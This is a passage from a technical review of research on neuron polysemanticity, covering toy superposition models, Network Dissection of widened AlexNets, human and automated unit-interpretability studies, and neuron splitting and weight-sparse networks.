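Even with two neurons per feature, few neurons were monosemantic when the input contained too many features at once. The number of monosemantic neurons began to fall once an average input contained about 16 features, and it fell smoothly until almost none remained at about 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found the reverse, that common features gave monosemantic neurons and rare ones gave polysemantic neurons, because in their networks the layer could drop features it had no room for. Here the features become impossible to recover exactly from the 64 input dimensions, and the network switches to a different, approximate method.

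Computing absolute values also turned out differently. The network had 2,048 neurons, again twice the number needed, since each absolute value takes two neurons. The cleaner networks had clearly lower losses, so the mixed ones were worse solutions. Negative starting biases were no longer enough to avoid them, and training also needed either a high learning rate or a slower decay of the biases. This is probably because the task takes longer to learn and the biases passed too quickly through the useful range. In the remaining task, where the network only had to produce a new random compression, negative starting biases again led to roughly one clean neuron per feature, even though the network never had to output features separately.

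### Does an L1 penalty separate features or lock them together?

Jermyn and colleagues also trained decoder networks with an L1 penalty on the activations. The penalty made neurons more monosemantic, and the best of these networks was about as monosemantic as one initialized with negative biases, but had a higher loss. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, the same kind of penalty keeps pairs of features on the same neuron.

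Much of the conflict disappears when each result is compared with the right baseline. Without the penalty, the collision model would be even more mixed, and every neuron would have some weight for every feature. So the penalty reduces mixing in both models. In the decoder, it favours the clean solution because the mixed one activates hundreds of neurons for each feature and so has a larger penalty, even when the error is the same.

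What still needs explaining is why collisions survive in one model and hardly at all in the other. For a layer with two neurons per feature, the collision count implies that about 128 of 512 features share a neuron. In the cleanest decoder run, at most four lacked a fully clean one. The two set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Collision model | Feature decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Features in each input | exactly one | eight on average |
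| What the layer receives | the features themselves | 64 mixtures of 512 features |
| Hidden activity | positive or negative | never negative (ReLU) |
| Bias on each neuron | none | learned |
| Incoming and outgoing weights | the same matrix | separate |

The ReLU is probably the most important difference. It makes each neuron active on only one side, so two features that share a neuron can't avoid interference by having opposite signs. Every shared neuron is therefore a malign collision of the kind that training resolves.

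The data contribute to the same effect, since any two features in the decoder sometimes appear together. The bias also matters, because it lets a neuron ignore the small overlaps that the random compression creates, so the neuron can become selective without any penalty. Neither team varied these differences one at a time, so the ranking is based on argument rather than measurement.

### Solutions from which training cannot escape

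However, a hidden ReLU does not guarantee that features separate. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders and related models, and found points where training can stall with mixed neurons. Their smallest example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two neurons. Neuron 1 fires for both features, while neuron 2 has zero weights and never fires. The model reconstructs both features as their midpoint, (½, ½), so the total error is 1. One neuron per feature would reduce it to 0.

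Training stops there anyway. Neuron 1's incoming and outgoing weights are each the best possible given the other, so neither set changes. Neuron 2 receives no gradient because it is silent. An idle neuron therefore can't always take over a feature. This may be one reason people who train sparse autoencoders often reset dead neurons.

Tang and colleagues also show that when neurons outnumber features, many different sets of weights reach zero error, and some of them contain no neuron that matches a true feature. In a synthetic test with four known features, the trained encoder directions missed all four, though the error was close to zero. This resembles the equal-loss solutions of Jermyn and colleagues, but not the two-neuron example, where the error is higher than necessary. More width makes the first problem worse by adding equal-loss solutions, but it should make it less likely that training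 ends with a higher error than necessary, since more neurons start out active. The theory describes which solutions exist, but not how likely ordinary training is to reach each one.

In the recent paper *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, Ashour applies catastrophe theory to toy models. The theory describes systems whose state jumps when a setting changes smoothly. According to the abstract, polysemanticity comes from superposition of sparse features, and the paper presents architectural, statistical and learning strategies for reducing or exploiting it. The abstract does not treat ample width as a separate case. If the theory does apply there, one would expect jumps between clean and mixed solutions, and perhaps results that depend on the direction in which a setting changes. The dependence on learning rate is consistent with this, but the smooth change with feature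 frequency is not.

### An experiment that could decide

The collision model predicts that neurons will mix features because its features never appear in the same input. The most useful experiment would therefore vary how often features appear together while keeping everything else fixed. Jermyn and colleagues varied how common the features were, but that also changed how many features shared the 64 input numbers at once.

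One design that avoids this uses 512 features and 1,024 neurons, divides the features into equal groups, and gives each input eight features from a single group. Each feature appears in one input out of 64 regardless of the number of groups, but the number of groups changes how often two members of the same group appear together. When a feature is present, any given other member of its group is also present about 1.4% of the time with one group, about 23% with 16 groups of 32, and always with 64 groups of eight. Features from different groups never appear together. The network should receive the features directly, without the random compression that created the 65 mixed neurons.

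For two groups of features, the collision model with an L1 penalty and no hidden ReLU predicts that if it doesn't matter which features appear together, about 64 shared neurons should remain, half of them joining features from the same group. If appearing together separates features, only the 32 or so neurons that join features from different groups should survive. But *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* implies that features that always appear together should merge again, and its theory allows this in both narrow and wide layers.

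Theories disagree most about features that rarely occur together. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) concludes that, in linear autoencoders with biological constraints, whether two variables get separate neurons depends roughly on whether their joint range is rectangular. Two features that can occur in any combination fill a square, while two that never occur together fill only two of its edges. On that account, even rare co-occurrence should favour separate neurons in the best solution. The training argument about the collision model suggests a gradual change instead, in which features separate only once they occur together often enough to outweigh the L1 penalty. Running the experiment at several penalty strengths would distinguish the two. Repeating it with a hidden ReLU and then with biases would show which of the differences in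 the table removes the collisions.

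## What happened when image networks were widened

There is no full list of the features in photographs, so studies of image classifiers measure neurons indirectly. Some compare each neuron with a large set of labelled pictures, and others test whether people can predict which images will activate it. Both methods have produced results about width, but neither measures how many features a neuron responds to, so a rise in the number of readable neurons doesn't always mean that neurons have become less mixed.

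### Matching units to labelled pictures

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured how well each unit of a convolutional network detected visible concepts. A unit here is a channel, whose output is a coarse map of where in the image it is active.

1. Collect labelled pictures. The researchers merged several existing image sets into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, while scene and texture labels apply to whole images.
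2. Find a threshold for each unit. They recorded the activations of unit k at every position in every image and chose the level T_k that only 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Turn each activation map into a mask. They enlarged the map to the size of the labels and marked the area where the activation reaches T_k. Call this area M_k(x) for image x.
4. Compare the mask with the labels. If L_c(x) is the area that shows concept c, the score is the intersection over union (IoU):

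$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Label the unit. If its best score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. The number of different concepts among a layer's detectors is its number of unique detectors, so twenty units that all detect dogs add only one.

A score of 1 would mean that the mask and the concept coincide exactly, so a cut-off of 0.04 requires little overlap. A unit's mask covers about 0.5% of the total image area. If airplanes also cover 0.5%, the unit passes the cut-off once 7.7% of its mask lies on airplanes. Chance alone would put only 0.5% of the mask there, so such a unit does favour airplanes, but it may respond mostly to other things. For a concept that covers 2% of the area, the unit needs 19% of its mask on the concept.

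Several unrelated concepts can therefore pass the cut-off for the same unit. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit may detect more than one concept, but they keep only the best label for each unit. In GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), one of the two best airplane detectors in the layers they examined also responded to white ellipsoids, and one of the two best dog detectors also responded to horses. Each of these units counts as one detector, just as a unit that responds to a single concept does.

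The automatic labels are nevertheless meaningful. Human raters agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier. Other raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of these units and the human description for 91%. Bau and colleagues also report that changing the 0.04 cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

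### Tripling AlexNet's last convolutional layer

In a preliminary experiment, Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. They replaced the fully connected layers that normally follow it with global average pooling, which reduces each unit's activation map to its average, and connected the 768 averages directly to the outputs. They trained the network on Places365, a set of 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

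The new network's accuracy was about 0.5 percentage points lower than that of the standard AlexNet, but its last convolutional layer had many more detectors and many more unique detectors. Increasing the layer to 1,024 and 2,048 units did not significantly raise the number of unique concepts further.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues added a version that also had three times as many units in the second, third and fourth layers. Its accuracy was about 0.5 points higher than the standard network's, and it had more unique detectors in every convolutional layer.

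Both papers show the counts in bar charts without printed values, but the charts' scales limit what the counts could be. The chart for the width experiment ends at 400 detectors and 120 unique concepts, so the 768-unit layer had at most 52 detectors and 16 unique concepts per 100 units. Another chart, which compares standard-width AlexNets trained on different tasks, ends at 100 unique concepts. The network trained on Places365 has the tallest bar, so its standard layer probably had between 80 and 100 unique concepts, or 31 to 39 per 100 units.

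The number of unique concepts rose with width, but the number per unit fell. Similarly, the count and the fraction of clean neurons moved in opposite directions in the toy decoder. The added units weren't necessarily mixed, because a second dog detector adds no unique concept even if it responds only to dogs.

### More detectors without cleaner units

A wider layer would produce this pattern even if its units were no cleaner than a narrower layer's. If half of all units are detectors at every width, and each one detects a random pick from 120 concepts the network can detect, then the expected number of different concepts among d detectors is 120 × (1 − (119/120)^d).

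| Width | Detectors | Expected unique concepts | Unique concepts per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 79 | 31 |
| 768 | 384 | 115 | 15 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 118 | 12 |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 120 | 6 |

The assumptions are invented, except for the total of 120, which is the top of the chart. But they reproduce a large rise between 256 and 768 units and almost none afterwards, even though a typical unit is the same at every width. This fits the theories of wide networks that treat neurons as independent draws, but the experiment is equally compatible with the scarcity view. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the units that were already detectors lost their secondary concepts, and Network Dissection discards that information.

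It is also uncertain how much of the rise came from width rather than from global average pooling. In a standard AlexNet, later layers can use context to separate the two meanings of a mixed unit. With global average pooling, each output is a weighted sum of the units' average activations, so no later nonlinear step can separate the meanings. This increases the pressure during training for each unit to be informative by itself. A network with 256 units and global average pooling would distinguish the effect of width from that of pooling, but neither paper reports one.

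In the version that Zhou and colleagues added, the second, third and fourth layers still feed into nonlinear layers, so the lack of later processing is a less obvious explanation for their extra detectors. Width therefore probably contributed to the number of unique concepts, though both changes also affect how the whole network trains. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because AlexNets that Bau and colleagues trained from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors.

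The measurement also covers only a unit's strongest activations. Zhou and colleagues show two units that respond to paintings and to horses when the threshold keeps the top 0.5% of activations. At looser thresholds, the best label for both units is the colour brown. Some neurons in the toy networks also seemed to respond to a single feature if only their strongest activations were counted. If widening removed only the units' weaker responses, the number of detectors might not change.

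### Why the number of concepts levelled off

Bau and colleagues offer two explanations for the plateau. AlexNet may have limited capacity to separate the factors behind an image, or only a limited number of separate concepts may be useful for classifying scenes. The extra units might also have detected things that Broden has no labels for.

The same paper's results for ResNet-152 help to choose between these explanations. ResNet-152 is much deeper than AlexNet and was trained on the same scene photographs. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, as many as the widest AlexNet, but it had the most unique detectors of all the networks tested. The scale on the chart of its results runs to 350, compared with 120 for the width experiment. The label set therefore contains many more detectable concepts than the widened AlexNets found. Scene classification can also support more of them, which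 counts against a limit set by the task. The most likely cause is AlexNet itself. Its five layers may not be enough to compute the missing concepts, in which case more units in the last layer can only repeat what the earlier layers make available.

The label set may still hide some gains. Zhou and colleagues note that a unit that detects the legs of wooden stools could score poorly on "chair" and so not count as a detector, and that some concepts, such as the corner of a room, have no label. If a wider layer replaced one chair detector with ten detectors for different parts of chairs, the count could fall. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the number of unique detectors may favour large networks.

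ResNet ranked first by total number of unique detectors, but VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units, ranked first by unique detectors per unit. These networks differ in much more than width, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of widening. It does show that which network looks most interpretable can depend on the measure used.

### Rotating the units

Network Dissection gives clearer evidence on whether single units are worth examining. If a layer spread its concepts over many units without regard to the neuron axes, random directions in the layer would match concepts as often as single units do. Earlier research had reported this, finding no difference in interpretability between individual high-level units and random combinations of them.

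Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to the output f(x) of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scene photographs. Each of the 256 units in the rotated layer, Qf(x), was a random mixture of all 256 original units. Rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it, but the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. With partial rotations, the number of unique detectors fell gradually as the rotation increased.

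Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both. They also froze the lower part of a network with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the layers above it. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original units and to 51.7% with rotated ones, though the original units were much easier to label.

In a layer of 256 units, training therefore favours the neuron axes, and the strongest form of the third view, in which single neurons have no special role, is wrong. This may not hold for wide layers, because the researchers rotated only layers of the standard width. If widening spreads features out, an unrotated layer of 768 or 2,048 units should lose its advantage over a rotated copy. If widening does not spread them out, the drop from rotation should stay large. Comparing the two versions would test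 the third view better than the number of detectors does, because both have the same width and the same information.

Such a test would also be relevant to the disagreement with Gilboa and Gur-Ari, who found that single neurons became harder to interpret in wide layers. Both results can be true, because Bau and colleagues counted the concepts that at least one unit in the layer detects, while Gilboa and Gur-Ari looked at randomly chosen neurons.

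Alignment with the axes also depends on how a network is trained. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

### Asking people to predict a unit's response

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested the scarcity view's prediction with human participants in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. One of their two reasons to expect better interpretability was that larger models should need less superposition.

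The study compared nine image models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly. The participant then picked which of two more images, one from each extreme, belonged with the strongly activating group. A unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%. About 30 people judged each unit. The study collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

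When the reference images were real photographs, every model scored about 80%. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest. When the references were synthetic images that maximize a unit's activation, scores were lower for every network tested this way.

Comparing ResNet-50 with WideResNet-50 comes closest to isolating the effect of width, since both have 50 layers. Both scored about 80% with real photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues had set 10 percentage points as the smallest gap that would matter in practice, and they found no practically relevant difference between any of the models.

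This is weaker evidence against an effect of width than it may seem, partly because the two networks differ little in width. The standard WideResNet-50 has twice as many channels as ResNet-50 in the inner convolutions of each block, but its block outputs are the same width. The researchers took units from the block outputs as well as from the convolutions, so some of the units they compared came from layers that were no wider.

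With this sample size, the comparison could also easily miss a real difference of less than four or five percentage points, though an effect that small would not make networks readable. The standard deviation in a pilot study was about 0.15, so with 84 units per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 2.3 percentage points.

The task is a further problem, because a polysemantic unit can score well. Suppose a unit responds equally often to cats and cars. A participant who sees a car in the middle can usually match it to the cars among the unit's nine strongly activating reference images. Those images would include no cars in only about one in 500 trials. If the unit instead responded to ten equally common subjects, the references would lack the right one 39% of the time. The test can therefore reveal units that mix many subjects, but it will rarely detect a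 unit with two or three clear meanings, and widening a layer might change exactly those units.

Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder for ResNet-50 and for a ResNet-50 trained on 400 million captioned images. They kept the same reference images but chose the two test images from less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic reference images it fell close to chance. People who can recognize what activates a unit most strongly evidently understand much less about its ordinary behaviour. The drop could come from secondary features that appear at weaker activations, or from a single feature that becomes less obvious. They didn't run the harder task on WideResNet-50 in the human study.

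### Scoring 70 million units without people

The human study cost about $12,000, which rules out testing every unit of many models. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For a test image q and a group of nine reference images E, let s(q, E) be the average similarity between q and the images in E. If q⁺ and q⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating test images, and E⁺ and E⁻ the two reference groups, the program computes

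$$\Delta = \big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)\big]-\big[s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)\big]$$

and turns Δ into a probability of answering correctly. The machine interpretability score is the average of this probability over 20 tasks.

The averaging makes the score somewhat more sensitive to mixed units than the human task is. If only half of the reference images show cars, a test image of a car resembles only half of the group, so Δ shrinks, while a person needs only one good match.

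The score agrees closely with human answers, with a correlation of 0.98 across the earlier study's models and 0.80 across individual units. Randomness in the human answers limits the correlation across units to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. New participants did best on the easy units and worst on the hard ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

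They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 ranked close together. ResNet-50 scored slightly higher on the standard task, and the wider WideResNet-50 scored slightly higher on a harder version with less extreme test images, so width had no consistent advantage in these scores.

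The researchers also looked for a relation between layer width and interpretability, which the superposition hypothesis led them to expect. They measured each layer's width relative to other layers of the same type in its network, then sorted convolutional and linear layers into five groups by relative width. Wider groups had higher average interpretability scores, with a Pearson correlation of 0.94 and a rank correlation of 0.70. For batch normalization layers, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.50. The researchers take this as a hint that making layers wider, rather than adding more layers, could make a model more interpretable.

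A correlation across five group averages can look much stronger than the relation across individual layers. Without the grouping, the Pearson correlation for convolutional and linear layers was 0.26, so relative width accounts for about 7% of the variation in the scores. For batch normalization layers it was 0.06. Five points in random order would produce a rank correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time. The scores of the least interpretable units also rose with width, which gives the trend some support because it means a few exceptionally clear units in wide layers do not explain it.

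Depth could explain some or all of the correlation between width and score. Scores also rise with depth over most of a network, and the ungrouped correlation between depth and score for convolutional and linear layers is 0.38, larger than the one for width. Convolutional networks usually have more channels in their later layers, so wide layers are often also deep. The researchers mention this confounder but do not report an analysis that holds depth fixed.

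Widening a network also doesn't necessarily change its layers' relative widths, since doubling every layer leaves them the same. The correlation compares wide and narrow layers that do different jobs within a network, so it does not show that a given layer becomes clearer with more units.

### Clearer units can still be less accurate ones

The automated study found that more accurate models tend to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5 between accuracy and average interpretability score. Similarly, when a single ResNet-50 was trained, its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the data, then declined as accuracy kept improving.

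Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognize. If so, a lower score may not mean more polysemanticity, because a unit that changes from detecting blue to detecting an unfamiliar combination of texture and shape may still respond to only one feature.

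Tests of how width affects neurons are hard to interpret when they rely on readability. A wider network may be more accurate because it detects more complex features, and its readability score can fall even if each unit detects only one of them. Testing whether width changes how much units mix features would require networks of different widths but similar accuracy, and a measure that distinguishes a unit with several clear meanings from a unit with one obscure meaning.

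Researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a ResNet-50 layer, using ten times as many units as the layer had. The layer's own units had an average interpretability score of 0.854, while the autoencoders' units reached averages of up to 0.922. Autoencoders brought little benefit in a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912. The ResNet layer therefore contained directions that were easier to interpret than its neurons, as one would expect if its features overlapped or were rotated away from the neuron axes. But the autoencoders combine extra width with a penalty on activity, so the gain doesn't show that ordinary training would use ten times as many neurons in the same way.

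*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measures better suited to a width experiment. Its clarity score measures how easily people can see a common theme in the images that activate a unit, and its polysemanticity score measures whether those images contain several distinct themes. A third score measures how redundant a set of concepts is. The paper compares the clarity and polysemanticity scores with human judgments from user studies. Applied to one architecture trained at several widths, these measures could show whether the extra units are less polysemantic, only easier to recognize, or copies of units that the narrower network already had.

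## Widening a network without adding weights

A layer with L inputs, m neurons and C outputs has m(L + C) weights, so doubling its neurons doubles its weights. Most of the wider networks in the previous section also had more weights, so either the extra neurons or the extra weights could explain a difference from the narrow versions. Researchers can separate the two effects by widening a layer and fixing enough of its weights at zero to keep the number of nonzero weights the same.

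Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, widened ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million weights, without adding weights. They fixed some of the wider network's weights at zero, choosing which ones at random before training. The normal network classified 68.0% of ImageNet test images correctly. Doubling the width of every layer raised accuracy to 70.2% with 45.7 million weights and to 70.0% with the original 11.7 million, so most of the benefit came from the extra neurons rather than the extra weights. At four times the normal width, the dense network reached 71.9% and the sparse one 70.5%, but the dense one had 15 times as many weights. The paper mainly measured accuracy, so its results don't show whether the neurons became less mixed. Random zeros don't always help, since the sparse layers that Jermyn and colleagues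 tried did worse than dense ones for the same amount of computation.

### Splitting one neuron into several

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* tests whether widening a network improves performance because features no longer have to share neurons. The researchers train a dense network with one hidden layer until it nearly converges. They then replace each neuron with α sub-neurons and divide its incoming weights among them, so that each input goes to exactly one sub-neuron. Each sub-neuron also gets a copy of the original neuron's bias and outgoing weights.

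Splitting leaves the number of incoming weights unchanged but multiplies the number of outgoing weights by α. To restore the original total, the researchers delete the smallest weights in the two matrices. They delete few weights when the network has one output, but with 512 inputs, eight neurons, 100 outputs and α = 4, they delete 2,400 of 7,296. The pattern of zeros then stays fixed while the split network and the original dense one both train for another 25 passes through the data.

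Suppose a neuron should detect two conditions, "inputs 1 to 4 are all on" and "inputs 5 to 8 are all on". With a weight of 1 on each input and a bias of −3, it fires whenever at least four inputs are on, but only two of the 70 ways to have exactly four on meet a condition. If we split it into two sub-neurons with a bias of −3 each, and one takes inputs 1 to 4 while the other takes inputs 5 to 8, each detects its condition perfectly and the total is still eight weights. If each sub-neuron instead takes two inputs from each condition, neither fires when the four inputs of one condition are the only ones on.

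### Eight clauses and eight neurons

The main test uses formulas of this kind, such as (x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈), extended to more clauses. The network must determine whether all the inputs in at least one clause are true. Each input belongs to exactly one clause, so each clause can be treated as one feature, and the researchers know which inputs belong to it. The formula is true for half of the examples. Some of the false examples are near misses, in which all but one of the inputs in a clause are true.

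With eight clauses, eight neurons and α = 2, the dense network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting its neurons at random raised accuracy to 88.7%, while splitting them by clause, so that no clause was divided between sub-neurons, raised it to 99.4%. The dense network had learned clear weight patterns for only four of the eight clauses, but all eight had them after the split by clause.

The researchers take this as support for the scarcity view. But the layer has ample width, since the task needs only one neuron for each of its eight clauses. In their data, inputs that are on have values between 3 and 3.5, and inputs that are off have values between 0 and 0.5. The four inputs of a clause therefore sum to at least 12 if the clause is complete and at most 11 if it is not. A neuron with a weight of 1 on each of these inputs and a bias of −11 fires only when the clause is complete. Eight such neurons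 solve the task without error, so the dense network fell short because training did not find this solution.

The 99.4% also depends on information the dense network did not have, because the researchers used the clauses to decide which inputs to keep together. The random split did not use the clauses, so its ten-point gain is the better estimate of the effect of extra neurons alone.

### How much less often sparse neurons collide

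The researchers estimate how much a random split reduces the chance that clauses share a neuron. Take n clauses of k inputs each, L inputs in total, and m dense neurons. After the split there are αm sub-neurons, and each receives L/α inputs, which the estimate assumes are a random choice. The probability that a given sub-neuron receives all k inputs of a given clause is

$$\binom{L-k}{L/\alpha-k}\Big/\binom{L}{L/\alpha}\;\approx\;\alpha^{-k}$$

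because each input arrives with probability 1/α. For two clauses, all 2k inputs must arrive, which has a probability of about α^(−2k). Count a collision whenever a neuron receives two whole clauses. In the dense layer every neuron receives every pair, which makes m·n(n − 1)/2 collisions. The ratio of the expected number after the split to the number before is

$$\frac{\alpha m\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\alpha^{-2k}}{m\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2}}=\alpha^{-(2k-1)}$$

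For α = 2 and k = 4 this is 2⁻⁷, or 1/128. With eight neurons and eight clauses, the dense layer has 224 collisions and the split layer should have about 1.75. Exact counting for 32 inputs gives about 0.5, because the approximation overstates the chance that eight particular inputs all reach a given neuron.

The estimate counts opportunities for mixing, which don't always produce mixed neurons. For example, a dense neuron that receives every input can still learn weights near zero for most of them. The estimate also ignores sub-neurons that receive two or three inputs from each of several clauses, which can also respond to a mixture.

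A random split also removes opportunities to detect a clause at all. In the dense layer, all m neurons can compute any given clause. After the split, the expected number of sub-neurons that can do so is αm·α^(−k), or m/α^(k−1), which is one when m = 8, α = 2 and k = 4. The researchers derive a condition for every clause to have at least one suitable sub-neuron, with a failure probability of at most ε:

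$$m > \alpha^{k-1}\ln\frac{n}{\varepsilon}$$

For eight clauses and ε = 0.05, this requires about 41 neurons before the split. With only eight neurons, about three of the eight clauses would typically have no sub-neuron that receives all four inputs. These missing sub-neurons probably explain much of the gap between the random split and the split by clause.

### More clauses, more neurons and real images

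The researchers varied the numbers of neurons and clauses and found that the gain from splitting was largest when there were few neurons relative to clauses. With eight clauses, the gain shrank as they added neurons to the dense network. With eight neurons, it grew with the number of clauses up to about 16, then levelled off. The gain persisted when they increased both together. Splitting by clause consistently did best, and random splitting usually beat the dense network.

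Results were similar for image classification. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, a random split raised accuracy from 63.5% to 79.8% with three neurons, but only from 85.2% to 86.1% with ten. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the researchers mostly trained classifiers on the outputs of CLIP, a pretrained image model. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 38.5% to 60.3% with three neurons and from 88.6% to 89.2% with 16. The accuracy of a five-layer classifier for all 1,000 classes rose from 23.8% to 25.1% with eight neurons per layer and by 0.1 percentage points with 16.

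They also varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes, as a rough substitute for the number of features. With ten neurons, the random split added 0.8 points for 40 classes and 5.9 points for 100. The gain persisted when neurons increased along with classes, at 0.9 points for 25 neurons and 100 classes.

These gains may not come from cleaner neurons. In nearly all of these tests the hidden layer is narrower than the number of classes, and four neurons can pass on only four numbers to separate 100 classes. Splitting them into 16 relaxes that limit even if each sub-neuron still responds to many things. In some tests the dense network also failed to learn at all, and fixing that is not the same as separating features. When the researchers trained a small convolutional network together with a classifier of four neurons, the dense version stayed at 1% accuracy, chance level for CIFAR-100, while the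 random split reached 27%.

On real images, the researchers grouped inputs with similar weights to try to get the same benefit as splitting by clause. This generally did no better than a random split. Either the groups didn't match the real features, or keeping features together matters less on these tasks.

### Did the neurons become less mixed?

For the Boolean task, the researchers measured mixing directly, using the capacity formula of Scherlis and colleagues and the similarity between neurons' weight vectors. Both measures improved after splitting and tracked the gains in accuracy, but they would also improve if splitting only added neurons and zeros.

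Total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, and even random feature directions score higher in a wider layer. In m dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/m, so each of n features has a capacity of about 1/(1 + (n − 1)/m), and the total is about

$$\frac{nm}{n+m-1}$$

The table compares this with the measured totals for networks that started with eight neurons. The largest average for a split network is 16.9, which is impossible with 16 neurons, so the comparison assumes α = 4 and 32 sub-neurons.

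| Clauses | Dense, measured | Random directions, 8 neurons | Split by clause, measured | Split at random, measured | Random directions, 32 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| 25 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| 32 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 16.9 | 13.8 | 16.3 |

Random directions reproduce most of the increase in total capacity, so the increase is no evidence that the trained directions became cleaner than the extra neurons alone would make them. This doesn't mean that the trained directions were random.

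Splitting neurons also lowers the similarity measure by itself, because it sets many weights to zero. Two sub-neurons of the same parent share no inputs, so their weight vectors are orthogonal. Sub-neurons of different parents share only about 1/α of their inputs, which divides their average similarity by roughly α if the weights are of similar size. For eight clauses, the dense layer's average similarity was 0.29, so with α = 4 the zeros alone should reduce it to about 0.07. The measured values after splitting and further training were higher, at 0.15 and 0.17, so if anything, the extra training seems to have restored some of the overlap.

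In a separate analysis, the researchers traced which weights each clause used. Networks split by clause generally had fewer weights shared between clauses, and their weights grouped the inputs by clause more accurately. This too follows partly from the split itself, which kept each clause's inputs together.

A control experiment gives better evidence on what caused the gains in accuracy. The researchers created the same number of sub-neurons with the same number of nonzero weights, but chose each sub-neuron's inputs independently, so that their inputs could overlap. The results on CIFAR-100, with CLIP outputs as inputs, were:

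| Neurons before the split | Dense (%) | Overlapping inputs (%) | Disjoint inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| 64 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 |

From 32 neurons on, the overlapping version was slightly worse than the dense network, so neuron count alone does not explain the benefit of splitting. At the smallest widths, though, it matched or nearly matched the disjoint version, so most of the large gains did not require disjoint inputs. By 128 neurons, the dense network had nearly caught up with the disjoint version.

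The researchers attribute the advantage of disjoint inputs to fewer collisions between features. Another possible explanation is that the overlapping version discards more of what the dense network had learned. If each of four sub-neurons independently picks a quarter of the inputs, about 32% of the parent's incoming weights are dropped. The collision estimate doesn't show which explanation is right, because it assumes independently chosen inputs, which fits the overlapping control better than the disjoint method.

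The researchers also let the pattern of zeros change during training by repeatedly restoring some random weights and deleting the smallest ones. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by a further 4.5% for networks that started with four neurons, 1.9% for eight and 0.5% for 16.

### Language models with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied weight sparsity to transformers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training small models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The models started dense and became sparser over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with very few connections can't easily combine many unrelated inputs. The researchers also limited activity so that about a quarter of the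 values at each point in the network were nonzero.

They measured interpretability by the size of circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many neurons and channels at their average activity as they could without the rest missing a target loss. They then counted the nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining parts.

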